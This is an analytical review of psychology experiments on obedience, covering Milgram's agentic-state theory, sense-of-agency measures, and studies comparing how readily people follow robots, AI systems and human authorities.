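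Anh Le, working with Caspar, used the same method in a study focused on identification, *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* (2026). The 70 participants in Ghent came from a range of national backgrounds and received no money for obeying or refusing. Le, who comes from South-East Asia, ran the sessions. Participants refused in 22.4 percent of all rounds, or about a third of the rounds in which they were ordered to shock. The half who identified more with Le refused as often as the half who identified less. The authors calculated that the data were about five times as likely if identification made no difference as if it did.

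This is good evidence that liking or feeling close to the person giving the orders is not what makes people comply, but it is weaker evidence against engaged followership as a whole. The questionnaire measures ties to a person, while Haslam and Reicher's explanation also includes ties to a cause. Hardly anyone in the study felt distant from the experimenter. Even the "low" group averaged 4.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, above the midpoint. An experiment in which some participants disliked the experimenter or the project would be a much better test.

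### The felt delay between act and effect

Milgram's theory is partly a claim about how it feels to act under orders. People's own accounts of this feeling are poor evidence, so researchers have used an indirect measure called temporal binding.

A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else moved their finger, such as a magnetic pulse applied to the part of the brain that controls movement. Researchers call this shortening *binding* and take stronger binding as a sign of a stronger *sense of agency*, the feeling that one caused an action and its effects. If the tone comes 500 milliseconds after the keypress, someone who guesses 420 milliseconds shows stronger binding, and so presumably a stronger sense of agency, than someone who guesses 450.

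People give longer estimates when they act on orders. In a 2016 experiment by Caspar and others, pairs of volunteers took turns taking money from each other or giving each other shocks, sometimes freely and sometimes on command, and binding was weaker on command. Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, repeated the money version online. The victim was fictitious and could not retaliate, and a recording gave the orders. On average, the 42 people in the analysis estimated the delay at 348 milliseconds when they chose freely and 370 when the voice told them what to do. It made no difference which condition came first.

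That is a gap of 21 or 22 milliseconds, small but in the direction Milgram's theory predicts. But it appears whether or not anyone gets hurt. Akyüz and colleagues found the same lengthening when the order was to leave the victim's money alone, and *Only giving orders?* reports the same pattern for orders to give or withhold a shock. Instructions weaken binding even in neutral laboratory tasks, though less strongly. Binding may therefore reflect how much choice a person has, and a person can have little choice without handing any moral responsibility to someone else. *Only giving orders?* also reports that people who gave the orders had a weaker sense of agency than people who acted freely, so the sense of agency that subordinates lose does not seem to transfer to their superiors.

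Le and Caspar found instead that participants underestimated the delay by about 77 milliseconds when they obeyed an order to shock and by about 108 when they refused one. When they obeyed an order *not* to shock, they underestimated it by about 100 milliseconds, nearly as much as when they refused. So in this experiment, obeying weakened the sense of agency only when it meant hurting somebody. This fits Milgram's theory better, because it is about people who distance themselves from harm.

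The two explanations make opposite predictions about people who identify with the experimenter. If people hand their agency over to an authority, those who identify with the experimenter should have a weaker sense of agency when they obey. If they have made the experimenter's goals their own, it should be stronger. Le and Caspar found that when participants obeyed an order to shock, sense of agency was almost the same in those who identified more with the experimenter and those who identified less. Only those who identified less had a stronger sense of agency when refusing than when giving the shock.

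Even this difference depends on how the researchers score the estimates. It appears when they rescale each person's estimates to that person's own average and spread, which removes differences in how people use the scale, but not when they use the plain error in milliseconds.

### Soldiers and officer cadets

Armies train people to follow orders, so a lasting agentic state ought to show up in soldiers if anywhere. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, gave volunteers the chance to shock another person for money, either freely or on command. Orders weakened binding in 39 civilian students, as usual. They made no reliable difference in 38 junior cadets, because the cadets' sense of agency was already low when they were free to choose.

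A second study compared junior cadets, senior cadets and privates, with about 30 people in each group. Like civilians, senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders, while privates resembled the junior cadets. Caspar and colleagues suggest that being at the bottom of a hierarchy reduces the sense of agency in general, and that training to be an officer, who will have to answer for decisions, strengthens it again.

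The evidence for this explanation is limited because the team compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone through training. The team checked whether cadets with a weak sense of agency drop out, which would leave those with a stronger sense to become seniors, but the cadets who stayed had weaker scores than those who left. The direct comparison between junior and senior cadets acting freely was also not statistically significant.

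In the first study, whether a ranked officer or a civilian gave the orders made no difference to binding. This result fits poorly with both theories, because for a cadet the officer is both the more legitimate authority and the more obvious member of the group.

In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) counted how often people refused harmful orders, which is what matters in practice. They put 53 officer cadets in a brain scanner, ordered them to shock a stranger and compared them with 56 civilians. In pilot sessions, nobody had disobeyed in the scanner because participants thought refusing would spoil the study. The researchers therefore told everyone they were not obliged to follow the instructions. After that, every cadet refused at least once. In the two parts of the experiment, 62 and 66 percent of cadets refused in at least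 a tenth of the rounds, compared with 75 and 71 percent of civilians.

Military habit may explain the cadets' somewhat greater obedience, but the payment could have contributed, because a cadet who shocked the stranger was raising money for a good cause. Participants earned five cents per shock. The civilians kept the money, while the cadets, who are not allowed to earn extra income on duty, had to give theirs to a charity or similar organisation of their choice.

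The binding scores conflict with those of Le and Caspar. In the scanner, participants' sense of agency was weaker when they disobeyed than when they obeyed, especially among the cadets. Yet the cadets with the strongest overall sense of agency refused most often. Because these results are mixed, binding does not yet reliably predict who will refuse an order. The sentence giving permission is more informative. If people who had never refused began to do so once they were told they could, a sense of obligation to the experimenter or to the success of the study had been holding many of them back.

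### Beetles in a coffee grinder

Götz and colleagues asked participants directly how responsible they felt. Participants had to tip live flour beetles, one at a time, into what looked like a working coffee grinder and press the button. A hidden double bottom kept the beetles safe. In one condition, the experimenter gave the instruction and told anyone who objected, "Follow my instructions. I am responsible." In the other, he used much the same words but added that the decision was the participant's.

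In the first experiment, 22 of 23 people killed the beetles when instructed to, but only 7 of 22 did so when they were also reminded that they were free to choose. In the second, 22 of 31 killed them without the reminder and 11 of 30 with it.

According to the agentic state explanation, people who killed the beetles on instruction should have felt less responsible than those who were told the choice was theirs. The second experiment found no such difference. People who complied rated their responsibility near the top of the scale in both conditions, and they felt more responsible for live beetles than for coffee beans or beetles that were already dead. Of all the experiments described here, this one counts most directly against Milgram's explanation.

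The results also give little support to Haslam and Reicher's explanation. Those who complied felt less pleasure and more tension after the task with live beetles than after the other tasks, and their skin conductance, a bodily sign of arousal, kept rising after they had finished. An engaged follower should have felt better by then. In videos of the first experiment, most obedient participants seemed to feel obliged, and few showed enthusiasm for research into "what destruction feels like". The prod that appealed to the purpose of the study persuaded few people. Götz and colleagues think the missing factor may be the kind of obligation people feel towards a partner in a joint task.

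These results fit the confrontation account fairly well. The experimenter stood across the desk, and being told "the decision is yours" makes it far less awkward to refuse. Someone who gives in to avoid a confrontation can still feel fully responsible and very uncomfortable, as these participants did.

Some evidence supports the other side. Caspar notes that volunteers in her earlier experiments reported feeling less responsible under orders than when they chose freely. In her 2021 study, volunteers who felt more responsible refused more often, and Le and Caspar found the same link in one of their analyses. But both studies asked about responsibility at the end, so people who had given many shocks may have played down their part to feel better about it.

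### Weaknesses in the methods

Apart from the online series, most of these experiments had 14 to 40 people per group. Le and Caspar planned their sample size to detect a very large difference, so they could have missed a modest effect of identification.

The participants were mostly students or people who sign up for paid studies, and they may be unusually willing to oblige a researcher. In Caspar's earlier work, 27 of about 800 volunteers (roughly 3 percent) disobeyed. The behaviour of such volunteers is weak evidence of how someone would respond to an unwelcome instruction at work.

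Real shocks have to be mild, the victim has agreed to them, and the agent knows what they feel like. Seventeen of Caspar's 70 obedient volunteers gave this as a reason for going along. They may have seen nothing wrong in the order, in which case they complied without obeying in the strict sense. Participants also took turns as agent and victim, and those who had been victims first tended to give about as many shocks as they had received, so some may have been copying their partner or retaliating. Pretended harm can be more serious, but the experiment then depends on participants believing it is real. No participant in the second beetle experiment voiced suspicion about the grinder, but Akyüz and colleagues did not check whether theirs believed in the victim.

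Le and Caspar's grouping of participants is another weak point. They had registered a plan to compare people who shared the experimenter's position as an international student with Belgian residents, but found that this did not predict well who identified with her. They instead used a median split, which divides the sample in half at the middle score, here 5.1. A participant who scored 5.0 was therefore grouped as "low" with someone who scored 3.1, while one who scored 5.2 counted as "high". The finding on refusals does not depend on the split, because a separate analysis of identification and eight other factors also found no link between identification and refusal. The finding on the sense of agency depends on both the split and the choice of scoring method, so it remains tentative until another team has repeated it.

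## Robots that tell people to carry on

The confrontation account predicts that far fewer people will continue when a machine gives the instructions. Several laboratories have run experiments with a robot in charge. One repeated the shock experiment, and most of the others asked people to continue a boring task.

### Shocks on a robot's instructions

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes an experiment with 40 people at SWPS University in Poland. Twenty took instructions from a professor and 20 from a humanoid robot, and all of them thought they were giving shocks to a learner in the next room. The experiment used a short version of Milgram's procedure with ten buttons, ending at 150 volts. Science in Poland, a news service, reports that 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten. The two who refused the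 professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at button 8.

The results could hardly be more alike, and Grzyb and his coauthors conclude that it made no difference who gave the instructions. But groups of 20 are too small to show that. For two rates of 90 percent in groups of this size, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 20) ≈ 0.095

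Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 percentage points either side of zero. This textbook formula gives intervals that are too narrow when rates are close to 100 percent. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable in such cases, calculates an interval for each group separately (70 to 97 percent here) and then combines the two. By this method, the true rate for the robot could be anywhere from about 21 points below the professor's to about 21 points above it.

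The study also had low *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a real difference. With 18 of 20 people obeying the professor, obedience to the robot would have had to drop to 11 of 20 for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups. If robots really lowered obedience from 90 to 70 percent, a study of this size would detect the drop only about one time in four. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the study would have needed about 70 people per group, or about 220 per group for a drop from 90 to 80 percent.

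Almost everyone finishes the short procedure, which makes any difference between robot and human experimenters even harder to detect. An earlier Polish study with ten buttons, 80 participants and a human experimenter also found 90 percent obedience, according to The Psychologist. The procedure also stops at 150 volts, where refusal was most likely in Milgram's sessions, so participants never have to decide whether to go further.

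The result does rule out a collapse in obedience. If only half of all people would press every button for a robot, the chance of 18 or more out of 20 doing so would be about one in 5,000.

How much this shows about robots depends on whether a human was nearby, which is unclear. Science in Poland reports that Maj directly supervised the whole experiment, but he could have done so from beside the participants or from another room. It is also unclear who participants thought the robot was acting for. The robot followed a script the researchers had written, and people who sign up for a university's study could reasonably assume that its robot was acting for the university.

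If a researcher from the university was standing near the robot, that person may have supplied much of the pressure to obey. Medical Xpress (2024) describes an experiment in which Doliński and Grzyb randomly assigned 160 people to four versions of the ten-button procedure, and people obeyed more when the experimenter was physically closer to them.

Researchers have also given language models the role of the teacher in Milgram's experiment. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the end, but such studies test models rather than people.

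### Boring work for a robot supervisor

Boring tasks soon make people want to stop, without the ethical problem of shocks. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had participants at the University of Manitoba change the endings of image files from .jpg to .png by hand, in batches that grew into the thousands. The supervisor, called Jim, was either a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat or a knee-high humanoid robot with a high-pitched voice. The researchers told participants twice that they could quit at any time. If someone objected, Jim urged them to continue, and the session ended after 80 minutes or the fifth objection. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 86 percent obeyed the human and 46 percent obeyed the robot.

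In this case, an operator in the next room controlled the robot, and Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that some participants realised this. The researchers had said that they were helping the engineering department test a new robot with advanced artificial intelligence, so participants who stayed may have done so to help the department.

Participants complained more crudely to the robot than to the actor, and sometimes swore at it, yet 76 percent considered it a legitimate authority. Several seemed nervous or guilty when it said it was notifying the lead researcher that the experiment was over. One pleaded with it not to and apologised, saying, "I didn't want to stop the research."

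The Manitoba group then varied the robot. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) found that about half of participants continued for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The rate was 46 percent for the small humanoid, 38 percent for a disc-shaped robot and 50 percent for a machine that looked like a computer server. The team found no effect of the robot's body or of whether participants thought it was acting on its own or under remote control, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect of either.

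In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) came closer to removing the human altogether. Participants searched grainy radar images for hostile vehicles and could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they asked, a human or robot coach told them to keep practising, in increasingly firm sentences adapted from Milgram. The experimenter left the room and secretly watched through a webcam, and the robots ran on a program with no hidden operator. Some participants talked back to the robot in strong language, which suggests they thought nobody was listening.

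The studies measured how long people kept practising between their first request to stop and their fifth. Sixty civilians lasted more than twice as long with a human coach as with a robot. The gap was wider in a second study of 91 US Air Force cadets, in which a robot about six feet tall kept people practising no longer than a small one built from a robot vacuum cleaner. Rank may explain some of the cadets' result, since their human coach was a fourth-year cadet and most participants were freshmen. The cadets lasted about as long with robots as the civilians had, so military training did not seem to make them more compliant with robots.

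Researchers at SWPS University used the file-renaming task again, this time with a humanoid robot called Pepper. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) found that 63 percent of participants obeyed the robot and 75 percent obeyed the human. A study would need about 250 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size, so the 12-point difference is weak evidence on its own.

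The difference in how people worked is more striking. The supervisor spoke up whenever a participant showed reluctance, for example by pausing for more than ten seconds. SWPS University reports that people renamed an average of 355 files under the human, at 23 seconds per file, and 224 under the robot, at 82 seconds per file. The robot figures cannot describe a typical participant, because 224 files at 82 seconds each would take more than five hours. A few people who stayed for the robot but had almost stopped working probably raised the average time per file.

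| Study | Task | Human in charge | Robot in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grzyb and colleagues | Shocks up to 150 volts | 90% obeyed | 90% obeyed |
| Cormier and colleagues | Renaming files | 86% obeyed | 46% obeyed |
| Haring and colleagues, civilians | Extra practice on radar images | 21.5 minutes | 9.6 to 9.8 minutes |
| Haring and colleagues, cadets | Extra practice on radar images | 27.6 minutes | 7.8 to 11.4 minutes |
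| Maj and colleagues | Renaming files | 75% obeyed | 63% obeyed |

### Is it easier to refuse a machine?

The boring-task studies partly support the confrontation account. In all of them, people complied less when a robot gave the instructions, and in most they complied much less. But the other explanations are also consistent with lower compliance, so this result alone does not favour the confrontation account over them.

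The account explains the remaining compliance less well. Nearly half of the Manitoba participants renamed files for 80 minutes because a knee-high robot told them to, and about as many did so for a box that looked like a server. People who swear at their supervisor are presumably not worried about seeming rude, so if they carried on anyway, they had some other reason.

One could argue that participants obeyed the robot because they dreaded a clash with the human who would later hear about a refusal. The participant who begged the robot not to tell the lead researcher fits this explanation well. If it is right, people should comply more with a remotely controlled robot than with one acting alone, because a person is listening to every complaint. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no such difference, but their groups were so small that they could easily have missed one.

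Haring and colleagues also gave participants a personality questionnaire. Neither agreeableness, which includes a wish for harmony, nor neuroticism, which can make people eager to avoid conflict, predicted how long people continued for a robot. Conscientiousness did among the civilians, with a correlation of 0.37, but not among the cadets, where it was 0.03. The team calculated these correlations only for people with robot coaches, so it's impossible to tell whether conflict-avoiding people comply less readily with robots than with humans or whether these traits don't matter in this task.

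The shock study could be the strongest evidence against the idea that people obey to avoid a scene. When Milgram's experimenter left and could be reached only by telephone, obedience fell by about two thirds. The same fall from 90 percent would put obedience far outside the interval calculated above. But if a researcher was standing next to the robot, participants still had someone to offend, and the result would not be evidence against the idea. On the evidence so far, the wish to avoid a scene probably explains a good part of the extra compliance that human supervisors get, but not much of the compliance that robots get.

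Milgram's theory does better if authority can pass through the robot to the people behind it. In the Manitoba and radar-image experiments, a human researcher first introduced the robot as an experimenter or coach. *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (Chang, Rea and colleagues, 2025) argues that the robots got their authority from this introduction. It contrasts them with a robot that people ignored when it asked them to keep a safe distance from each other. Cormier and colleagues also noticed that participants could treat a person, rather than the robot, as the real authority.

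Chang's own experiment fits less well. In an online study, 942 people watched videos of a Pepper robot making requests. In one version, the robot conversed freely, reacted after irregular delays and seemed to know what people were doing without looking at them. Participants complied with more of its requests in that version, even though they rated its authority lower. Perhaps they thought it was more capable, or suspected that a human was operating it. The experiment can also reveal little about the agentic state, because renaming files hurts nobody.

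Engaged followership predicts half-hearted work for a leader whom people see as an outsider, and the slow work under Pepper seems to fit. But in the radar-image studies, people who kept practising were as accurate for a robot as for a human, and the cadets spent more time on each image with the small humanoid than with the human coach. In another experiment, a Pepper robot in a position of authority persuaded only about 25 percent of men and 45 percent of women. In Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the robotics researcher Shane Saunderson attributes this partly to the lack of a shared identity between people and the robot. That is plausible, but Saunderson also speculates that the men felt threatened, which has more to do with resisting a superior than with group membership.

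Reliance may account for some of the gap between human and robot coaches. Several participants in the radar-image studies complained that the coach's feedback did not help them learn, and Haring and colleagues point out that people are less forgiving of machines that are useless. But reliance is a poor explanation for why some participants kept practising, because they had little reason to believe that the coach was right. Their displayed score was already above the pass mark, and in the last of the four prompts the coach acknowledged that their performance was sufficient before telling them that it was "absolutely essential" to continue.

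### Following a robot away from the marked exit

Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology describe an experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to an account quoted in Schneier (2016), *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, the researchers asked 42 volunteers to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. For some, the robot went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice. For others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

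Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door and saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through had exit signs over it, but all of them followed the robot, even when it had performed badly earlier.

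This is reliance and not obedience, because the volunteers already wanted to get out and the robot gave them directions for doing so. Nobody had to overcome a wish to refuse. In the file-renaming studies, people already knew that they wanted to stop, and believing that the robot was accurate would not have given them a reason to stay. Robinette's team suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure", but they meant a source that people are more likely to trust under time pressure, which is closer to a doctor's authority than an officer's. Alan Wagner, one of the team, also spoke in terms of reliance in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), a talk about people who "overtrust" robots and depend on them when they shouldn't.

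Following the robot can still be called reliance even though it had just failed in front of them. Getting lost on the way to a meeting is weak evidence about whether an emergency robot knows the fire exits, and a frightened person has little time to think about it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the only method the team found for persuading people not to follow the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some people went where it directed them, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. They were ignoring the evidence in front of them, which is a clear example of automation bias.

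Errors should weaken reliance but not obedience, as with the clerk whose program was often wrong. Most of the evidence points to reliance. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, for example, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

Robinette and his colleagues could not rule out other motives. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. The researchers had asked them at the start to follow the robot, and some may have assumed that the request still applied, in which case they were obeying the researchers rather than the robot.

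## Experiments with AI rules, instructions and advice

Most AI systems that direct people do so through text on a screen, unlike robots, which talk to people in person. Several teams have compared what people do when they get similar text from an AI or a human. People followed a pointless rule about as often when it came from an AI as when it came from a human, and the same was true of advice to lie. They were less willing to follow an AI supervisor than a human one.

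### A pointless rule that costs money

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people would comply with a rule that cost them money to follow. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, and one disappeared every second. Participants could press a "Stop" button at any point to keep the remaining coins, worth ten cents each. The screen also showed a minus sign that changed to a plus after 12 seconds. The rule was to press the button only after the change, and participants did not know in advance when it would come. Someone who pressed the button at once kept $2.00, while someone who followed the rule kept at most $0.80.

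Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it affected no one else. Before starting, participants had to show that they understood the payoffs and knew who had chosen the rule. ChatGPT had chosen it for 487 participants, and another American user of Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, had chosen it for 490. Compliance was 64.3 percent with ChatGPT's rule and 63.9 percent with the human's.

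With nearly 500 people per group, this comparison is far more precise than the one in the robot shock study. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference extends about six percentage points either side of zero. However, participants who followed the rule gave up less money than it appears, because the coins task was one of four and a random draw decided which one set their bonus. If all four were equally likely to be drawn, following the rule cost about 30 cents on average.

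Reliance cannot explain the result, because the rule contained no information about how to earn more. Nor did a favourable attitude to AI predict compliance with ChatGPT's rule. Fear of confrontation does not explain the result either, since participants were alone at their computers. The experiment does not test the agentic state, because nobody was harmed and participants therefore had no responsibility to hand over.

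The result does fit Künstler's idea that people can apply a rule without thinking of it as anyone's order. Suri and colleagues also asked participants whether they would follow the rule if up to 20 percent of others disapproved of breaking it, if 21 to 40 percent did, and so on. More than a third said they would follow it in every case, and a similar share said they would do so only if enough other people disapproved.

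Participants may also have seen the rule as the researchers' own, whoever had supposedly chosen it. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they had experienced the rule as coming from a real person. The average was only 3.43 in the human group and 2.45 in the ChatGPT group. If both groups saw the researchers as the real authority, the name attached to the rule would hardly matter.

### AI supervisors and the fear of being judged

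*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 people. Participants were consistently less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one. One experiment used real incentives, so the gap extends beyond what people say they would do.

The result of the first experiment was partly explained by *perceived mind*, or how much people saw the supervisor as having thoughts and feelings. Two follow-up experiments varied how much mind the supervisor seemed to have, one comparing two AI supervisors and the other comparing two human supervisors.

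Each of the main explanations can account for people complying less with a supervisor that seems mindless, so this effect doesn't favour any one of them. In a separate finding about blame, *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) reports that people who were led to see more mind in an AI blamed it more when things went wrong. This fits Milgram's theory, in which people need someone to hand responsibility to.

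It is tempting to read the result of Lanz and colleagues as moral resistance to a machine that asks for something wrong. But Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, found a similar gap when the supervisor recommended something good. In six experiments, 1,642 people imagined themselves at work. In the first, they said how many of 832 weekend hours a year they would give to environmental projects. A human or AI supervisor then recommended 416 hours, and they could revise their plan. The score was

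compliance = (final plan − first plan) / (recommendation − first plan)

so 0 means no change and 1 means moving all the way to the recommendation. The average was 0.67 with the human supervisor and 0.34 with the AI. In a second experiment, about walking to raise money for charity, the averages were 0.64 and 0.45.

This score is unstable for anyone whose first plan was already close to the recommendation. For example, someone who changes their plan from 410 hours to 380 scores −5. Scores in the first experiment varied almost three times as much in the AI group as in the human group, so a few such people may have lowered the AI group's average. The walking experiment has much less of this problem and is the better evidence.

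Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to *evaluation apprehension*, or worry about what someone will think of you. People felt less of it with an AI supervisor. This explanation is close to the confrontation account, although an employee can care about a boss's opinion without fearing a confrontation. People complied more when the AI supervisor seemed more human.

Comparing what people say aloud with what they write down gives a better idea of their motives. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. Others heard a synthetic voice that they took for an AI, which gave its answer either alone or with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went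 against what most people consider right. Participants answered aloud and also filled in their own form.

The AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the six actors did, while the AI that gave answers without reasons swayed them much less. In the group with actors, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with only 2.6 percent for the AI that gave reasons. People apparently agreed with the actors aloud to avoid a clash but disagreed in private, whereas those who followed the AI seem to have believed it. One participant who had heard only answers without reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me?", and pointed out that a crowd might judge.

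The experiment had no group in which humans gave reasons, so people may have been persuaded by the reasons alone, regardless of whether an AI or a human gave them. It is also unclear what people were persuaded of. The paper describes the scripted answers as following strict moral rules, but its examples of the AI's reasoning include counting lives, and it concludes that the AI made people more inclined to count lives too.

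### Advice to lie

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested whether advice, which people can ignore without defying anyone, can still lead them to cheat. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number. One in ten received a payment that depended on the report, from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six. Nobody could check an individual roll, but honest reports would average about 3.5, so a clearly higher average is a sign of lying.

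Before reporting, most participants read a short text urging them either to be honest or to report a high number, while one group got no advice. Other people had written half of these texts, and GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, had generated the rest after being trained on the human-written ones. Some participants knew whether a person or the model had written their text, while others knew only that the two were equally likely.

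People who received no advice reported an average of 3.98. Among those who did not know the source of their advice, advice to lie raised the average to 4.59 when AI had generated the text and 4.58 when a person had written it. Advice to be honest made no detectable difference, with averages of 4.00 for AI-generated text and 3.92 for human-written text.

Telling people that their advice to lie came from an AI did not make them more honest. Those who knew the source reported an average of 4.61. Legislators often propose labels disclosing AI sources, and the European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to identify themselves, but a label does little to deter someone who welcomes the advice. People who were not told the source guessed it correctly 49.9 percent of the time, no better than chance.

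Leib and colleagues think people use such advice as an excuse to do something profitable that they already wanted to do. Participants who had read advice to lie rated lying as more justifiable (41 out of 100) than those who had read advice to be honest (28 out of 100). If this is right, neither obedience nor reliance is needed to explain their behaviour.

Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, but that supports this idea less than it seems to. Without advice, the average was 2.02 points below the maximum but only 0.48 above the honest average. Advice to lie moved the average about 30 percent of the way to the maximum. If advice to be honest had moved it 30 percent of the way to the honest average, it would have fallen by only about 0.14, too little for this experiment to detect.

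More surprisingly, people who knew the source of their advice held an AI about as responsible as a human. On a scale from 0 ("I am fully responsible") to 100 ("The advisor is fully responsible"), their answers averaged 28 for the AI and 27 for the human, so they kept most of the responsibility themselves. People may therefore blame a program even though it cannot really take the blame. However, participants answered after reporting their number, when some of them had lied and may have wanted to excuse it.

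People seem more likely to resist when a request to cheat is explicit. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) found that people were much more likely than machines to refuse a request to cheat fully, even though they had a financial incentive to comply.

### Advice about killing

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) looked at advice to people who were unsure of the facts, whereas people in the die-rolling experiment knew the true number. Participants saw pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike can do, then played a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each. Half the photographs carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants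 had to say which symbol it had carried.

After participants gave an answer, a robot agreed or disagreed with them. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It disagreed in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right.

| | 135 students in the laboratory | 423 people online |
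|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or hold back reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98 percent of the time. The rates of change in the table include both correct and mistaken first answers. People kept correct answers somewhat more often than mistaken ones. If first answers were as accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed as in the others, people in the laboratory would have given up about 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their mistaken ones. The online figures do not fit that assumption. Because accuracy fell only when the robot disagreed, the loss over all 12 rounds was about half as large as the table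 suggests.

Most of the evidence suggests that people relied on the robot's judgment. Those who thought it more intelligent changed their answers more often. People who changed their answers had also been less confident at the start than those who kept them, averaging 49 out of 100 compared with 66 in the laboratory. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task higher than their own, at 3.78 out of 5 compared with 2.85. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been justifying what they had done.

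The online experiment also tested social pressure fairly well. The humanlike robot argued with people who disagreed with it and thanked those who changed their minds. A plain machine in another version showed its verdict in a text box and never reacted to people's choices. People changed 67.9 percent of their answers when the humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1 percent when the plain machine did. Reluctance to contradict the robot can therefore explain only a small part of the effect.

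Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, partly because a robot that disagrees half the time should arouse suspicion. But two independent observers who are each right 72 percent of the time would disagree in about five of 12 rounds, so six disagreements gave participants little reason to distrust the robot. Participants were unsure of what they had seen and could not learn that the robot was guessing, so listening to it was not foolish. This makes the experiment weaker evidence of automation bias than the robot evacuation studies. The experiment also did not try to reproduce how armies identify targets.

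The participants in *Robots in the moral loop* had some military training and knew their adviser. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work through command exercises for three months, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with six million deaths, to sacrificing the civilians to save the soldiers, with four million deaths.

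Each cadet made a choice, then read a recommendation from a robot or human assistant to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. About 49 percent of cadets with a robot assistant and 48 percent of those with a human assistant changed their answer. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their first choice.

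Remarks about simply following the assistant never made up more than 8 percent of the cadets' explanations. Most cadets wrote about the number of lives or the innocence of civilians. Some said they distrusted the robot, including one who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These explanations look more like persuasion than obedience, though the cadets may have found their reasons after choosing. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from cadets reconsidering on their own. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the true difference between the robot and human groups could be as large as about 26 percentage points in either direction.

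### Why the source matters only sometimes

| Study | What people received | Result with an AI | Result with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and colleagues | A rule that cost them money | 64.3% followed it | 63.9% followed it |
| Lanz and colleagues | An unethical instruction from a supervisor | Less compliance | More compliance |
| Xu and colleagues, first experiment | A supervisor's recommendation to volunteer | Compliance score of 0.34 | Compliance score of 0.67 |
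| Leib and colleagues | Advice to lie, source unknown | Average report of 4.59 | Average report of 4.58 |
| Tossell and colleagues | Advice to minimise total deaths | 49% changed their answer | 48% changed their answer |

People complied more with a human than with an AI when they could picture someone judging them, such as a supervisor or the other people on a call. They did not when the human was a stranger who had chosen a rule or written a paragraph of advice. The cadets did know their human adviser, but they read his recommendation in a survey. The robot studies mostly fit this pattern too, since the human supervisors who got more work out of people were in the room with them. Fear of judgement therefore seems a good explanation for why people comply more with humans, but it cannot explain why so many comply with an AI at all.

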